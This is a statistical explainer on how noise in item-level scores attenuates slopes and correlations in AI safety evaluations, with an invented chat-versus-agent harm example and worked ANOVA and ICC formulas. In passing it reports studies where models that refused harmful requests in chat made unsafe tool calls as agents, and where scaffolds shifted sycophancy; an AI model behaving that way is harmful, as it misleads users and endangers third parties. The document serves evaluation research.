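# Using repeated samples to correct noisy scores in AI safety evaluations

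## How noise in item scores weakens a measured relationship

A safety evaluation gives a language model a set of test cases and scores its responses. Each test case, such as a request for help with fraud, is called an *item*. Most readers of an evaluation look only at the average over items, but researchers also use the item scores to test whether the requests that produce harmful answers in one setting also do so in another, or to pick out the worst requests for a closer look. An item score is noisy because it usually rests on one or a few randomly sampled outputs. This noise makes relationships between scores look weaker than they are, an effect statisticians call *attenuation*, or regression dilution. The psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Epidemiologists regularly encounter it because one blood pressure reading or one day's food diary poorly estimates a person's long-run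 average. Their most common remedy, regression calibration, uses repeated measurements to estimate the noise and correct for the weakening.

### Why an item's score changes

Benchmarks score responses in different ways. Of the five harm benchmarks compared in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), three give a yes-or-no verdict, one grades from 1 to 5, and one grades from 0 to 1. All five use another language model, the *judge*, as the grader. Language models also grade tests of agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a payment system. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, a judge compares the agent's output with a rubric and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit (*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, 2026).

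A *draw* is one output together with its score. A second draw for the same item can give a different score, partly because models pick their words at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how much randomness goes into each word). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts changed label at least once between refusal, partial help and compliance. Even at temperature zero, where a model always takes its most probable next word, 5 to 12% of prompts changed label. For one model, at least 9 of these 81 changes came from the judge rather than the model under test.

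The wording of a request also adds noise. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses clusters of paraphrases with the same intent to find where a small rewording flips a model from accepting to refusing. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) estimated the size of this kind of noise, though for multiple-choice questions rather than harmful requests. They scored each question under 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order, with no random sampling. For every model, at least 35% of the variance between questions under a single combination was noise.

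The judge that scores the responses is another source of noise. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested 12 versions of a judge's instructions while keeping the responses, the definition of harm and the judge model fixed. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Agreement between judges can also depend on what they are judging. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges correlated at 0.990 on refusals of harmless requests but at 0.356 on compliance with harmful ones. A single judge's verdict can also change when a response is translated. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated responses into five other languages and had each judge rate their safety again. On advice in regulated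 fields such as finance, chance-corrected agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance) ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for five judges, although raw agreement never fell below 80%. A sixth judge gave every response the same verdict.

### Safety questions that have this form

The most practical relationship to measure is probably whether a model's behaviour in chat predicts its behaviour as an agent. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models 384 harmful requests each, once as plain chat and twice with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had earlier found the same kind of divergence.

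Gupta and colleagues ran each request in chat only once, so each refusal label comes from a single draw. The model might have helped with some of the refused requests on another try, which may explain part of the gap. For one of Larsen's models at temperature 1, a single draw matched the label from many draws 90.3% of the time. Noise of that size could account for a fair share of a 10% gap, but it is unlikely to account for a large part of a 52% gap, the top of the range.

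Noise can also weaken the measured correlation between two tests of the same safety concept. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks, with outputs sampled at temperature 1. Model rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Each data point is a model whose score averages up to 1,000 items, so random draws have little effect on the rankings unless the models' scores are very close. Desai and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers mean different things by the same word, which is a more likely cause of the weak correlations. Noise matters more in comparisons between items, because each item's score rests on only a handful of draws.

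In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model's harm scores in chat predict its harm scores as an agent. The evaluator has 200 harmful requests, each with a single fixed wording. For each request, the evaluator samples three chat responses, has a judge score each one for harm from 0 to 10, and averages the three scores. The same model then gets each request as an agent, and a judge scores the harm of its actions. The example assumes that each extra point of chat harm truly goes with 0.60 extra points of agent harm.

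### The classical error model and the attenuated slope

On the chat side the evaluator wants the *target value*, X, which is the average score a request would get over all the wordings and draws that the evaluator means to generalise to. (For a yes-or-no score, X is a probability. A request may have a target value of 0.3 although every single draw scores 0 or 1.) The evaluator has only the *observed score*, W. The classical error model connects the two:

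W = X + e

Here e is noise that averages to zero for every item and is independent of the target value, the outcome, and the noise in other measurements of the same item. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, also assume that e has the same variance throughout. These are strong assumptions. For example, a judge that is too harsh with every response violates the assumption that the noise averages to zero.

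Suppose the outcome Y, the agent score, follows a straight line in X with slope β, plus scatter unrelated to X and e. The least-squares slope of Y on W is their covariance divided by the variance of W:

slope = cov(Y, W) / var(W)

Put X + e in place of W and work out each half:

cov(Y, X + e) = cov(Y, X) + cov(Y, e) = β var(X) + 0

var(X + e) = var(X) + 2 cov(X, e) + var(e) = var(X) + 0 + var(e)

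The first zero holds because the noise is independent of the outcome, the second because it is independent of the target value. Dividing one line by the other gives

slope = βλ, with λ = var(X) / (var(X) + var(e))

The National Cancer Institute's *Measurement Error*, a primer for nutrition researchers, gives the same derivation and calls λ the *attenuation factor*. It lies between 0 and 1 and, under classical error, equals the *reliability* of W, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from target values. Noise adds variance to W without changing its covariance with Y, so the same rise in Y spreads over a wider range of W and the fitted line is flatter.

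In the invented case, the target values have a variance of 4, and the noise has two sources. The chosen wording makes some requests look worse and others better, which adds a variance of 1. Sampling adds a variance of 3 per draw, which averaging three draws reduces to 1. Averaging doesn't reduce the wording variance, because all three draws use the same wording. So var(e) is 1 + 1 = 2, λ is 4/(4 + 2) = 4/6, and the evaluator measures a slope of 0.60 × 4/6 = 0.40. With one draw per request, the slope would have been 0.60 × 4/8 = 0.30.

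Increasing the number of requests from 200 to 20,000 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 0.40. The choice of requests does affect the slope, because λ depends on how much the items truly differ. If the evaluator kept only one narrow category of request, with a variance of 1 between target values and the same noise, λ would fall to 1/3 and the slope to 0.20, even though the model's behavior had not changed.

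Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in a short course on measurement error, note that a test of whether the slope is zero stays valid, since βλ is zero only when β is. But the test loses power. The National Cancer Institute approximates the effective sample size as λ times the actual one, so the 200 requests give about as much power as 133 requests with noise-free scores. The points also scatter more widely around the line. In a simulation that Carroll and Ruppert use, the true slope is 1 and the predictor has as much noise as signal. The formulas give a slope of 0.5 and an increase in the variance around the line from 0.11 to 0.61.

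An evaluator who wants to forecast a new request's agent score from its chat score should use 0.40 if the chat score is measured the same way, with three draws at one wording, because it will be just as noisy. But 0.40 is wrong as an estimate of how agent harm changes with the model's underlying tendency in chat.

Correlations shrink by a related rule, which is Spearman's result of 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of W × reliability of the outcome score)

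A correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations. Noise in either score inflates that score's standard deviation, so noise in the outcome now lowers the result too. In the invented case, if only the chat score is noisy, the measured correlation is √(4/6), or 82%, of the true one. If the agent score is equally noisy, it is 67%. Li and Ni apply the same rule to scores computed from AI models. The rule requires the errors in the two scores to be independent.

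### What noise biases and what it only blurs

Not every use of the scores suffers in this way. Under classical error, the common ones divide as follows.

| Use of the scores | Effect of the noise | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Item score as predictor | Bias: slope shrinks by λ | 0.40 in place of 0.60 |
| Correlation between two item scores | Bias: shrinks towards zero | 82% of the true value, if only the chat score is noisy |
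| Ranking items, or counting those past a cut-off | Bias: extremes look too extreme | Standard deviation of scores 2.45 in place of 2.00 |
| Mean over all items | No bias, less precision | Standard error 0.17 in place of 0.14 |
| Item score as outcome in a linear model | No bias, less precision | Slope stays 0.60 if all the noise is in the agent score |

Noise in item scores has little effect on the mean because errors in opposite directions cancel. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Noise between repeated calls accounted for a large part of the variance for a single item but under 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark mean. A team that cares only about the mean could reasonably decide that repeated sampling is not worth the money, but the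 same decision would be a mistake for a team that uses the item scores as a predictor.

Noise in item scores also makes it harder to tell two models apart, especially when their scores are close. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. With one answer per question and no pairing of questions, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

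Averaging over many items protects the mean only from noise that averages to zero. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored one set of responses to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark with several procedures. The benchmark's own procedure marked 97% of the responses unsafe, while the procedure from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, marked about 12%, a gap that adding more items would not close.

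Noise distorts item rankings because a high score is partly due to chance. In the invented case, if a request's chat score is 3 points above average, the best linear estimate of its target value is only 2 points above average (3 × 4/6). An evaluator who reruns the 20 worst requests should therefore expect them to get milder scores the second time, even though the model is the same. Noise also pushes upper percentiles too high and lower ones too low, as the National Cancer Institute notes.

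In a linear model, noise in the outcome Y does not bias the slope if it is uncorrelated with X, because it adds nothing to cov(Y, X) and the slope does not depend on the variance of Y. An evaluator who wants the slope and can draw extra samples for only one variable should therefore draw them for the predictor.

### Several predictors at once

With one noisy predictor the slope can only shrink. With several, Keogh and White warn, the bias can go in any direction. For two noisy predictors the estimated slope of the first becomes

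Λ₁₁β₁ + Λ₁₂β₂

where Λ₁₁ plays the part of λ and Λ₁₂ lets some of the second predictor's effect leak into the first. The National Cancer Institute calls terms like Λ₁₂ contamination factors.

Suppose the evaluator adds a second chat score, for how specific each response is. Let it have the same variances as the harm score (4 for target values and 2 for noise, with the two noises independent), and let the two target values correlate at 0.5. Then Λ₁₁ is 0.625 and Λ₁₂ is 0.125. If the true slopes are 0.60 for harm and 0.10 for specificity, the regression gives about 0.39 for harm, which is too low, and 0.14 for specificity, which is too high. Even if specificity had no effect, its slope would be about 0.08, because the noisy harm score accounts for only part of the effect of harm and some of the rest is attributed to specificity.

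Noise in one predictor can distort the coefficient of another that is measured without error. Carroll and Ruppert show this for comparisons between groups, which evaluators often make. Suppose half of the 200 requests concern cybercrime and half fraud, and the cybercrime requests have target values 2 points higher on average. The evaluator asks whether cybercrime requests do more harm in agent form than fraud requests of equal chat harm, and adjusts for the noisy chat score. The variance of target values within each group is 3, so the within-group attenuation factor is 3/5, and the adjustment removes only three fifths of the difference that chat harm explains. The regression therefore estimates that cybercrime requests are worse by 0.4 × 0.60 × 2 = 0.48 points, even if the true difference is zero.

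## Deciding which variation counts as noise

In the invented case, the error variance of 2 depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The evaluator wanted each request's average score over all reasonable wordings, so the effect of the one wording used counted as noise. Someone who cares only about that exact wording would include its effect in the target value, and the error variance would fall to 1. The scores, their total variance of 6, and the measured slope of 0.40 would stay the same, but the correction would be smaller.

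A wider target would also average over judges. One judge scored all the chat responses, so part of the variance of 4 between target values may come from how that judge reads particular requests. If that part is 1, the three targets compare as follows, with each corrected slope equal to 0.40 divided by λ.

| Target value of a request | Variance of target values | Error variance | λ | Corrected slope |
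|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over draws, at this exact wording | 5 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.48 |
| Average over draws and wordings | 4 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.60 |
| Average over draws, wordings and judges | 3 | 3 | 3/6 | 0.80 |

All three slopes are correct answers to different questions, provided that the effects of the wording and the judge on the chat score do not carry over to the agent score. An extra point of harm at one wording predicts a smaller increase in agent harm than an extra point of average harm, because part of the single-wording point is due to the wording and does not carry over.

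Generalizability theory, a framework from psychology that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variance of a score by source and counts a source as error only if the claim is meant to hold across it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to simulated ratings, in which three language models rate 120 short texts by learners of English, five times under each of four versions of the scoring instructions. True differences between texts have a variance of 1.089. Disagreements over particular texts across models, instructions, and combinations of the two add 0.278, and repeated runs add 0.108. A single rating has a reliability of 0.93 if the claim concerns one model with one set of instructions, because the 0.278 then counts as signal. The reliability falls to 0.74 if the claim extends to other models and instructions, because the 0.278 then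 counts as error.

The gap can be much wider in real data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines agent leaderboards, which rank whole models instead of scoring single requests. An agent's *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its tools and turns its outputs into actions, and some models suit some scaffolds better than others. That fit is part of what a buyer choosing a model and scaffold together wants to measure, but it is noise for a researcher ranking the models alone. Depending on the benchmark, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems of model and scaffold, and 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Each benchmark had so few scaffolds that even unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

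### A rule for replicates and protocols

Li and Ni give a rule for classifying each setting in an evaluation. A setting is a *replicate* if the reported result does not specify its level and any level could stand in for another. The evaluator averages over the levels of a replicate and treats the variation between them as noise. A setting is a *protocol* if the result does specify its level, as "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of solved examples in the prompt. Each level of a protocol has its own target value, and the evaluator reports it separately. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat a setting as a protocol.

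Deciding whether two wordings are interchangeable takes some judgement. Messing requires them to have the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Kishore warns that paraphrases that alter the rubric inflate the error variance, while paraphrases that barely differ conceal it. Among harmful requests, "how do scammers forge invoices?" and "forge an invoice for me" share a topic, but they are separate items because a model could sensibly answer one and refuse the other.

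An evaluator can always reduce the noise by naming more settings, but doing so narrows the claim. In Kishore's example, the average over four sets of instructions and three models has a reliability of 0.93 if the models stand for language models in general, and 0.98 if the claim covers only those three. The higher figure is legitimate, but it gives no information about what a fourth model would have scored.

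Li and Ni fix the role of every setting before the analysis, so that the data cannot influence the choice. An evaluator who had already seen corrected slopes of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.80 could easily find a reason to prefer one of them. The choice also depends on the data if an evaluator pools two settings only when a test finds no difference between them, and the guaranteed limit on false findings then no longer holds.

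The decision also determines which samples to collect. The invented data set has only one wording per request, so its three draws contain no information about the wording variance of 1. An evaluator who decides afterwards that wording is noise will have to run more wordings.

### What each mistake costs

Li and Ni measured the effect of getting the roles wrong by comparing 15 open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Their main benchmark was a set of 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy, each with four answer options. Every model answered every question under all 16 combinations of four wordings and four option orders, both zero-shot (no examples in the prompt) and two-shot (the same two solved examples before each question). They treated wording and option order as replicates and the number of examples as a protocol.

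For each pair of models, Li and Ni averaged the difference in correctness over the 16 combinations and then over the questions, separately for zero-shot and two-shot. They made the 95% confidence intervals wide enough to hold for all pairs on a benchmark at once. They named a winner only if the same model was clearly ahead in both settings. Eleven of the models also answered questions from three other benchmarks, for 270 pairs in total. The same model was clearly ahead in both settings in 221 pairs. In 33 pairs, neither model was clearly ahead in at least one setting. In the other 16, one model was clearly ahead in zero-shot and the other in two-shot.

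On ARC-Easy, for example, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points zero-shot and led it by 16.6 points two-shot. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead, which doesn't match the result in either setting. When Li and Ni treated the number of examples as a replicate and averaged the settings before comparing the models, they got a single winner in 15 of the 16 cases where the ranking had reversed.

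All but one of the reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 0.885 zero-shot to 0.677 two-shot, apparently because of how the examples were formatted. Li and Ni had put the two examples in the same message as the question. When they presented them as earlier turns of a chat instead, two-shot accuracy with the options in their original order rose from 0.67 to 0.89, about the zero-shot level. They ran this check on four models and only on ARC-Easy, so the format may not explain the reversals on the other benchmarks. Still, the ARC-Easy result depended on where the examples were placed, so "two-shot" is too vague a name for the protocol.

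The wordings were also not fully interchangeable for this model. The examples in the message lowered its score by 10 to 12 points under three wordings and by 51 points under the fourth. For most comparisons, though, wording did behave like a replicate. Li and Ni wrote four new wordings after settling their verdicts, and only 1 of the 93 winners on ARC-Easy changed.

They also simulated benchmarks in which the right answer was known. When the true ranking reversed between settings, averaging gave a false overall winner for 64.6% of pairs, while separate analysis never did. When the true ranking was the same in both settings, separate analysis gave the right result for 89.5% of pairs, and averaging did so for nearly all of them. When the models were almost equal, these figures were 4.5% for separate analysis and 33.3% for averaging. Separating settings unnecessarily can therefore waste a lot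 of statistical power, but adding more items can make up for that, whereas it can't correct the error from averaging two opposite results.

This makes the protocol a sensible default for comparing models, but it is less safe for correcting a slope. If an evaluator treats wording as a protocol, readers who take the result to hold for any wording will believe the slope is 0.48 when the answer to their question is 0.60, and more data would not reduce the error.

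### Whether the items are a sample

The same choice arises for the benchmark's questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of a benchmark score in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is performance on all the similar questions that could have been included.

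For benchmark accuracy, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions, so the only error comes from inconsistent performance on each question. For generalised accuracy, a repeat would use new questions, so differences in difficulty between questions also count as error. In the invented case, the mean harm score has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.10 as an estimate for these 200 requests, and √(6/200) = 0.17 as an estimate for requests of this kind. Unlimited draws at the same wordings would lower the first figure to 0.07 but the second only to 0.16.

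Evaluators often compute the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, which gives 0.17 here. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this formula is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. A developer could therefore have statistically significant evidence that a new model is safer on these 200 requests, but not that it is safer on the wider population of similar requests.

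A benchmark's average score doesn't show how much of the variance is between questions and how much is between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question in "Penguins in a Table" than in "Formal Fallacies", and their performance varied more from question to question. With the same number of questions and attempts, the benchmark accuracy for "Formal Fallacies" would be less certain, and its scores on individual questions would be noisier predictors.

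The variance between requests is error only when the evaluator wants to estimate a mean for a wider population of requests. When the evaluator wants to know whether harm in chat predicts harm in agent tasks, the same variance of 4 is signal, because the evaluator can't estimate a slope unless the requests differ.

### The usual roles in a safety evaluation

The sampling seed, the number that starts the random choice of words, is the easiest setting to classify. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so variation between seeds counts as noise. Temperature is different because it controls how much results vary between seeds. In Larsen's tests, five seeds gave conflicting labels for 13 to 24% of prompts at temperature 1, more often than at temperature zero. Messing compares temperature to a dose, which a researcher sets rather than samples. Kishore notes that a low temperature makes runs consistent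 but doesn't change the variance from prompts and models.

Messing also treats the judge model as fixed, even though judges can account for much of the variance in a safety benchmark, because evaluators usually choose the judge deliberately and do not mean to generalise to others. The judge's instructions are harder to classify. Most benchmarks treat them as an implementation detail, but rewording them can greatly shift the measured rate of harm. Zhang therefore recommends publishing the exact text, which makes it part of the protocol, and suggests that benchmarks could also report the range of results over several wordings.

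The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, can change the policy being measured. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Every model refused more readily when the system prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, although three were tested on only about 30 requests. The models' ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed less, and less consistently. Averaging scores over such prompts would combine different policies into one that no one had requested.

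Researchers disagree about whether differences between scaffolds count as noise. Messing treats different scaffolds as prompt variants, which an evaluator would average over. But Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that models can react to the same scaffold in opposite ways. Gringras gave six models questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The models answered both directly and through a "map-reduce" scaffold, which divides a prompt among several model calls and combines the answers. With the scaffold, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. The scaffold removed the answer options from most of the divided calls, so the shift may partly reflect the changed question format. Either way, a score from one setup could not be used in place of a score from the other.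 Averaging over scaffolds makes sense only for a claim about how the model behaves across scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues show how unreliable that claim is when an evaluation covers only two or three scaffolds.

| Setting | Usual role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | Replicate | No result names it, and any seed can stand in for another |
| Temperature | Protocol | The evaluator sets it, and it changes the size of the noise |
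| Wording of the request | Replicate | Paraphrases with the same intent are interchangeable, unless the claim is about one exact wording |
| Judge | Protocol | Evaluators choose it deliberately, and its instructions can move the result |
| System prompt | Protocol | It changes how readily a model refuses |
| Agent scaffold | Protocol | The same scaffold can make one model score better and another worse |

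## Estimating the error variance from repeated samples

The invented case came with its variances, but with real scores an evaluator has to estimate them, which takes at least two draws per item. If a request gets one draw and scores 7, its target value may be 7, or it may be 4 with an unlucky draw, and the evaluator cannot tell which. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, makes the same point about tables of models and questions, where one answer per cell is not enough to distinguish a model's particular talent for a question from a lucky guess. With repeated draws, the evaluator can estimate the noise variance from how much the scores for the same item vary. Subtracting the noise's contribution from the variance between items leaves an estimate of the signal variance.

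### From mean squares to reliability

The standard method is a one-way analysis of variance. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, set it out for medical measurements, with patients in place of test items and repeated readings in place of draws. Take N items with K draws each. Write W_ik for the score of item i on draw k, M_i for the item's mean over its draws, and M for the mean of all the scores. The *mean square within items* is

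MSW = Σ (W_ik − M_i)² / (N(K − 1))

This is the average of the items' own sample variances. A request whose three draws score 2, 5 and 5 has a mean of 4 and squared deviations of 4, 1 and 1, so its own variance is 6/2 = 3. The *mean square between items* is K times the variance of the item means:

MSB = K Σ (M_i − M)² / (N − 1)

In the invented case MSW comes to 3. The item means have a variance of 6, so MSB is 3 × 6 = 18.

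Let σ_w² be the noise variance of one draw and σ_b² the variance of the true differences between items. An item mean contains the true value plus noise of variance σ_w²/K, so on average MSB equals K(σ_b² + σ_w²/K), or Kσ_b² + σ_w². MSW on average equals σ_w². Solving for the two components gives

σ_w² = MSW = 3

σ_b² = (MSB − MSW) / K = (18 − 3)/3 = 5

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) turns these mean squares into an estimate of reliability. It has one value for a single draw and another for the mean of K draws:

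ICC for one draw = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1)MSW) = 15/24 = 0.625

ICC for the mean of K = 1 − MSW/MSB = 1 − 3/18 = 0.833

The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, links the two. If ρ₁ is the ICC for one draw, the ICC for the mean of K draws is

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁) = (3 × 0.625)/(1 + 2 × 0.625) = 0.833

Li and Ni stress that a correction must use the reliability for the same number of replicates as the score it corrects. Dividing the three-draw slope of 0.40 by the three-draw reliability of 0.833 gives 0.48, and so does dividing the one-draw slope of 0.30 by the one-draw ICC of 0.625. Dividing the three-draw slope by the one-draw ICC would give 0.64, which is too high.

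The result is the slope for these exact wordings, because the σ_b² of 5 includes the wording variance of 1.

The one-way method suits draws because their numbering is arbitrary. It suits replicates less well when each replicate applies one setting to every item, such as one of four standard instructions. An instruction that raises every score by a point increases MSW, even though it doesn't change the differences between items or, therefore, the slope. In that case Li and Ni use a two-way analysis, which removes each replicate's overall shift before measuring the noise.

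### What happens without the subtraction

The variance of the item means overestimates the between-item variance. In the invented case it gives 6 instead of 5, because the means still contain a third of the noise variance. Wang explains that using more questions doesn't remove this bias, because the same bias enters at every question. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, by drawing five answers per question from a store of 1,000 and estimating how much the true gap between two models varied from question to question. Without subtracting the remaining noise variance, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

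Omitting the subtraction can also lead an evaluator to run more repeats than necessary. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and other tools. Their formula for the between-question variance omits the subtraction. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimated ICC fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64, and they concluded that complex tasks need at least 32 runs for a stable ICC. But the omission alone would produce most of this decline. Given the 64-run figures, it would lead to estimates of about 0.48 with two runs and 0.35 with eight. With the subtraction, the estimate is roughly right on average even with two runs, and further runs only make it more precise.

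### Pass/fail scores

When each draw is simply harmful or not, an item's target value is a probability p, and one draw has a noise variance of p(1 − p). The evaluator observes only the fraction of harmful draws, f. Putting f in place of p gives too small a variance on average, because f lies closer to its own draws than p does. The remedy is a factor of K/(K − 1):

σ_w² = average over items of K/(K − 1) × f(1 − f)

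σ_b² = variance of f across items − σ_w²/K

If four of five draws are harmful, f(1 − f) is 0.16 and the item contributes 0.20. These are the same estimates as before, because MSW applied to zeros and ones gives the first line and (MSB − MSW)/K gives the second. They use only the average noise, even though p(1 − p) differs from item to item.

The estimate of σ_b² can be negative. Suppose that each of 200 requests has the same 10% chance of a harmful answer. The true between-item variance is zero, but with three draws per request, the fractions of harmful answers still vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.09/3 = 0.03. The evaluator subtracts an estimate of this 0.03, and the result falls below zero about half the time. Li and Ni estimated reliabilities as low as −0.06 from real data on how hard images are to classify, using two training runs as replicates. If the estimate is negative,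 the evaluator has not detected any true differences between the items and cannot get a usable λ from it.

### Why repeats help a slope more than a mean

Whether repeats are worthwhile depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit for a benchmark's mean. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times per problem under each of two prompts. LeetCode's judge passed or failed each of the 15,840 programs. They left two models out of the summary figures because of their decoding settings or output limits. For the other 14, the median ICC of a single run was 0.744 under the more detailed prompt and 0.774 under the shorter one.

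As an estimate for all problems of this kind, a model's mean score has a variance of

(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / N

Repetition shrinks only the second term, which was already small because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval of the mean by only 14% for the median model and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the noisiest scores relative to its true differences.

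Zhou and colleagues also show that treating the 495 runs of one model as independent observations gives an interval of the wrong width. For a claim about new problems, the interval is about half as wide as it should be, because five runs of one problem give much less information than runs of five different problems. For a claim about only these 99 problems, it is about twice as wide as it should be.

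If a single-run score with an ICC of 0.744 is used as a predictor, the estimated slope is about 74% of the true slope, provided that the score's noise is unrelated to the outcome. The formulas above give the following figures for that ICC.

| Runs per problem | Share of the true slope that remains | Reduction in the width of the mean's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | none |
| 2 | 85% | 7% |
| 3 | 90% | 9% |
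| 5 | 94% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 12% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% |

Both columns depend on the same ratio of noise to signal. Unlimited runs would divide the variance of the mean by 1.34 (1/0.744) and the width of the interval by the square root of that, about 1.16. Adding about a third more problems would narrow the interval by the same amount, but the slope would still be 26% too small, however many problems were added.

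### When noise outweighs the differences between items

Wang also writes the total variance of a score as the sum of these two parts, but names them as sources of error in an estimated mean. *Prediction noise* (σ_w²) comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* (σ_b²) comes from which questions were sampled.

Wang's main finding is that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise across many benchmarks, so averaging repeated answers greatly improved precision. This seems to contradict the LeetCode result, but Wang compares two models question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes this shared difficulty. It doesn't remove the prediction noise, because each model's draws are independent. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically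 less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

This matters for anyone who uses a difference between models as a predictor. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A is more harmful than model B as an agent on the same requests where it is more harmful in chat. Assume that each model has the variances from the invented case, 5 between items and 3 per draw, and that the two models' true item values correlate at 0.8. The difference has a between-item variance of 2 × 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 and a noise variance of 3 + 3 = 6. With one draw per model, its ICC is 0.25, although each model's own score has an ICC of 0.625. Three draws per model would raise the ICC of the difference only to 0.5.

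Temperature also affects the relative sizes of data noise and prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues ran most of their models at 0.3, so an ICC of 0.744 is probably too high for evaluations that sample at 0.8 or 1. Both studies scored answers for correctness, and their results may not hold for refusals.

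Some evaluators measure prediction noise by running the whole benchmark K times and taking the spread of the K overall scores. This wastes information because it uses only K numbers, when the runs provide K for every question. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, where every answer was a coin flip, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on disagreement within each question.

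### Choosing the number of repeats

For a mean, one run per item is often best. If an evaluator can afford B runs in total, the variance of the mean is σ_b²/N + σ_w²/B. As Mustahsan and colleagues point out, only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the runs, and it is smallest when there are as many items as possible. This reasoning treats new items as free. Zhou and colleagues add their cost and find that the best number of runs per item is

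K = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of a new item / cost of a run))

In the invented case, σ_w²/σ_b² is 3/5, so three draws per request are optimal if writing and checking a new request costs as much as 15 draws. On the LeetCode problems, five runs per problem would be optimal only if a new problem cost as much as 70 to 90 runs.

For a slope, the evaluator can turn the Spearman–Brown formula around to find how many draws give a chosen reliability R:

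K = R/(1 − R) × (1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁

With a ρ₁ of 0.625, a reliability of 0.90 takes six draws and 0.95 takes twelve. Because returns diminish quickly, it usually makes sense to stop at a moderate number of draws and correct for the remaining noise. If the claim covers all wordings, even unlimited draws at one wording leave λ at 4/5 and the slope at 0.48.

Other statistics need far more repeats. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) examines comparisons of two models against human ratings, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is. It uses a simulator fitted to real rating data, in which one model rates items just as people did and the other is a slightly distorted copy. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few to detect the distortion reliably. With mean absolute error (the average distance between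 a model's ratings and the human ones), a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item. The exact number depends on the size of the simulated distortion.

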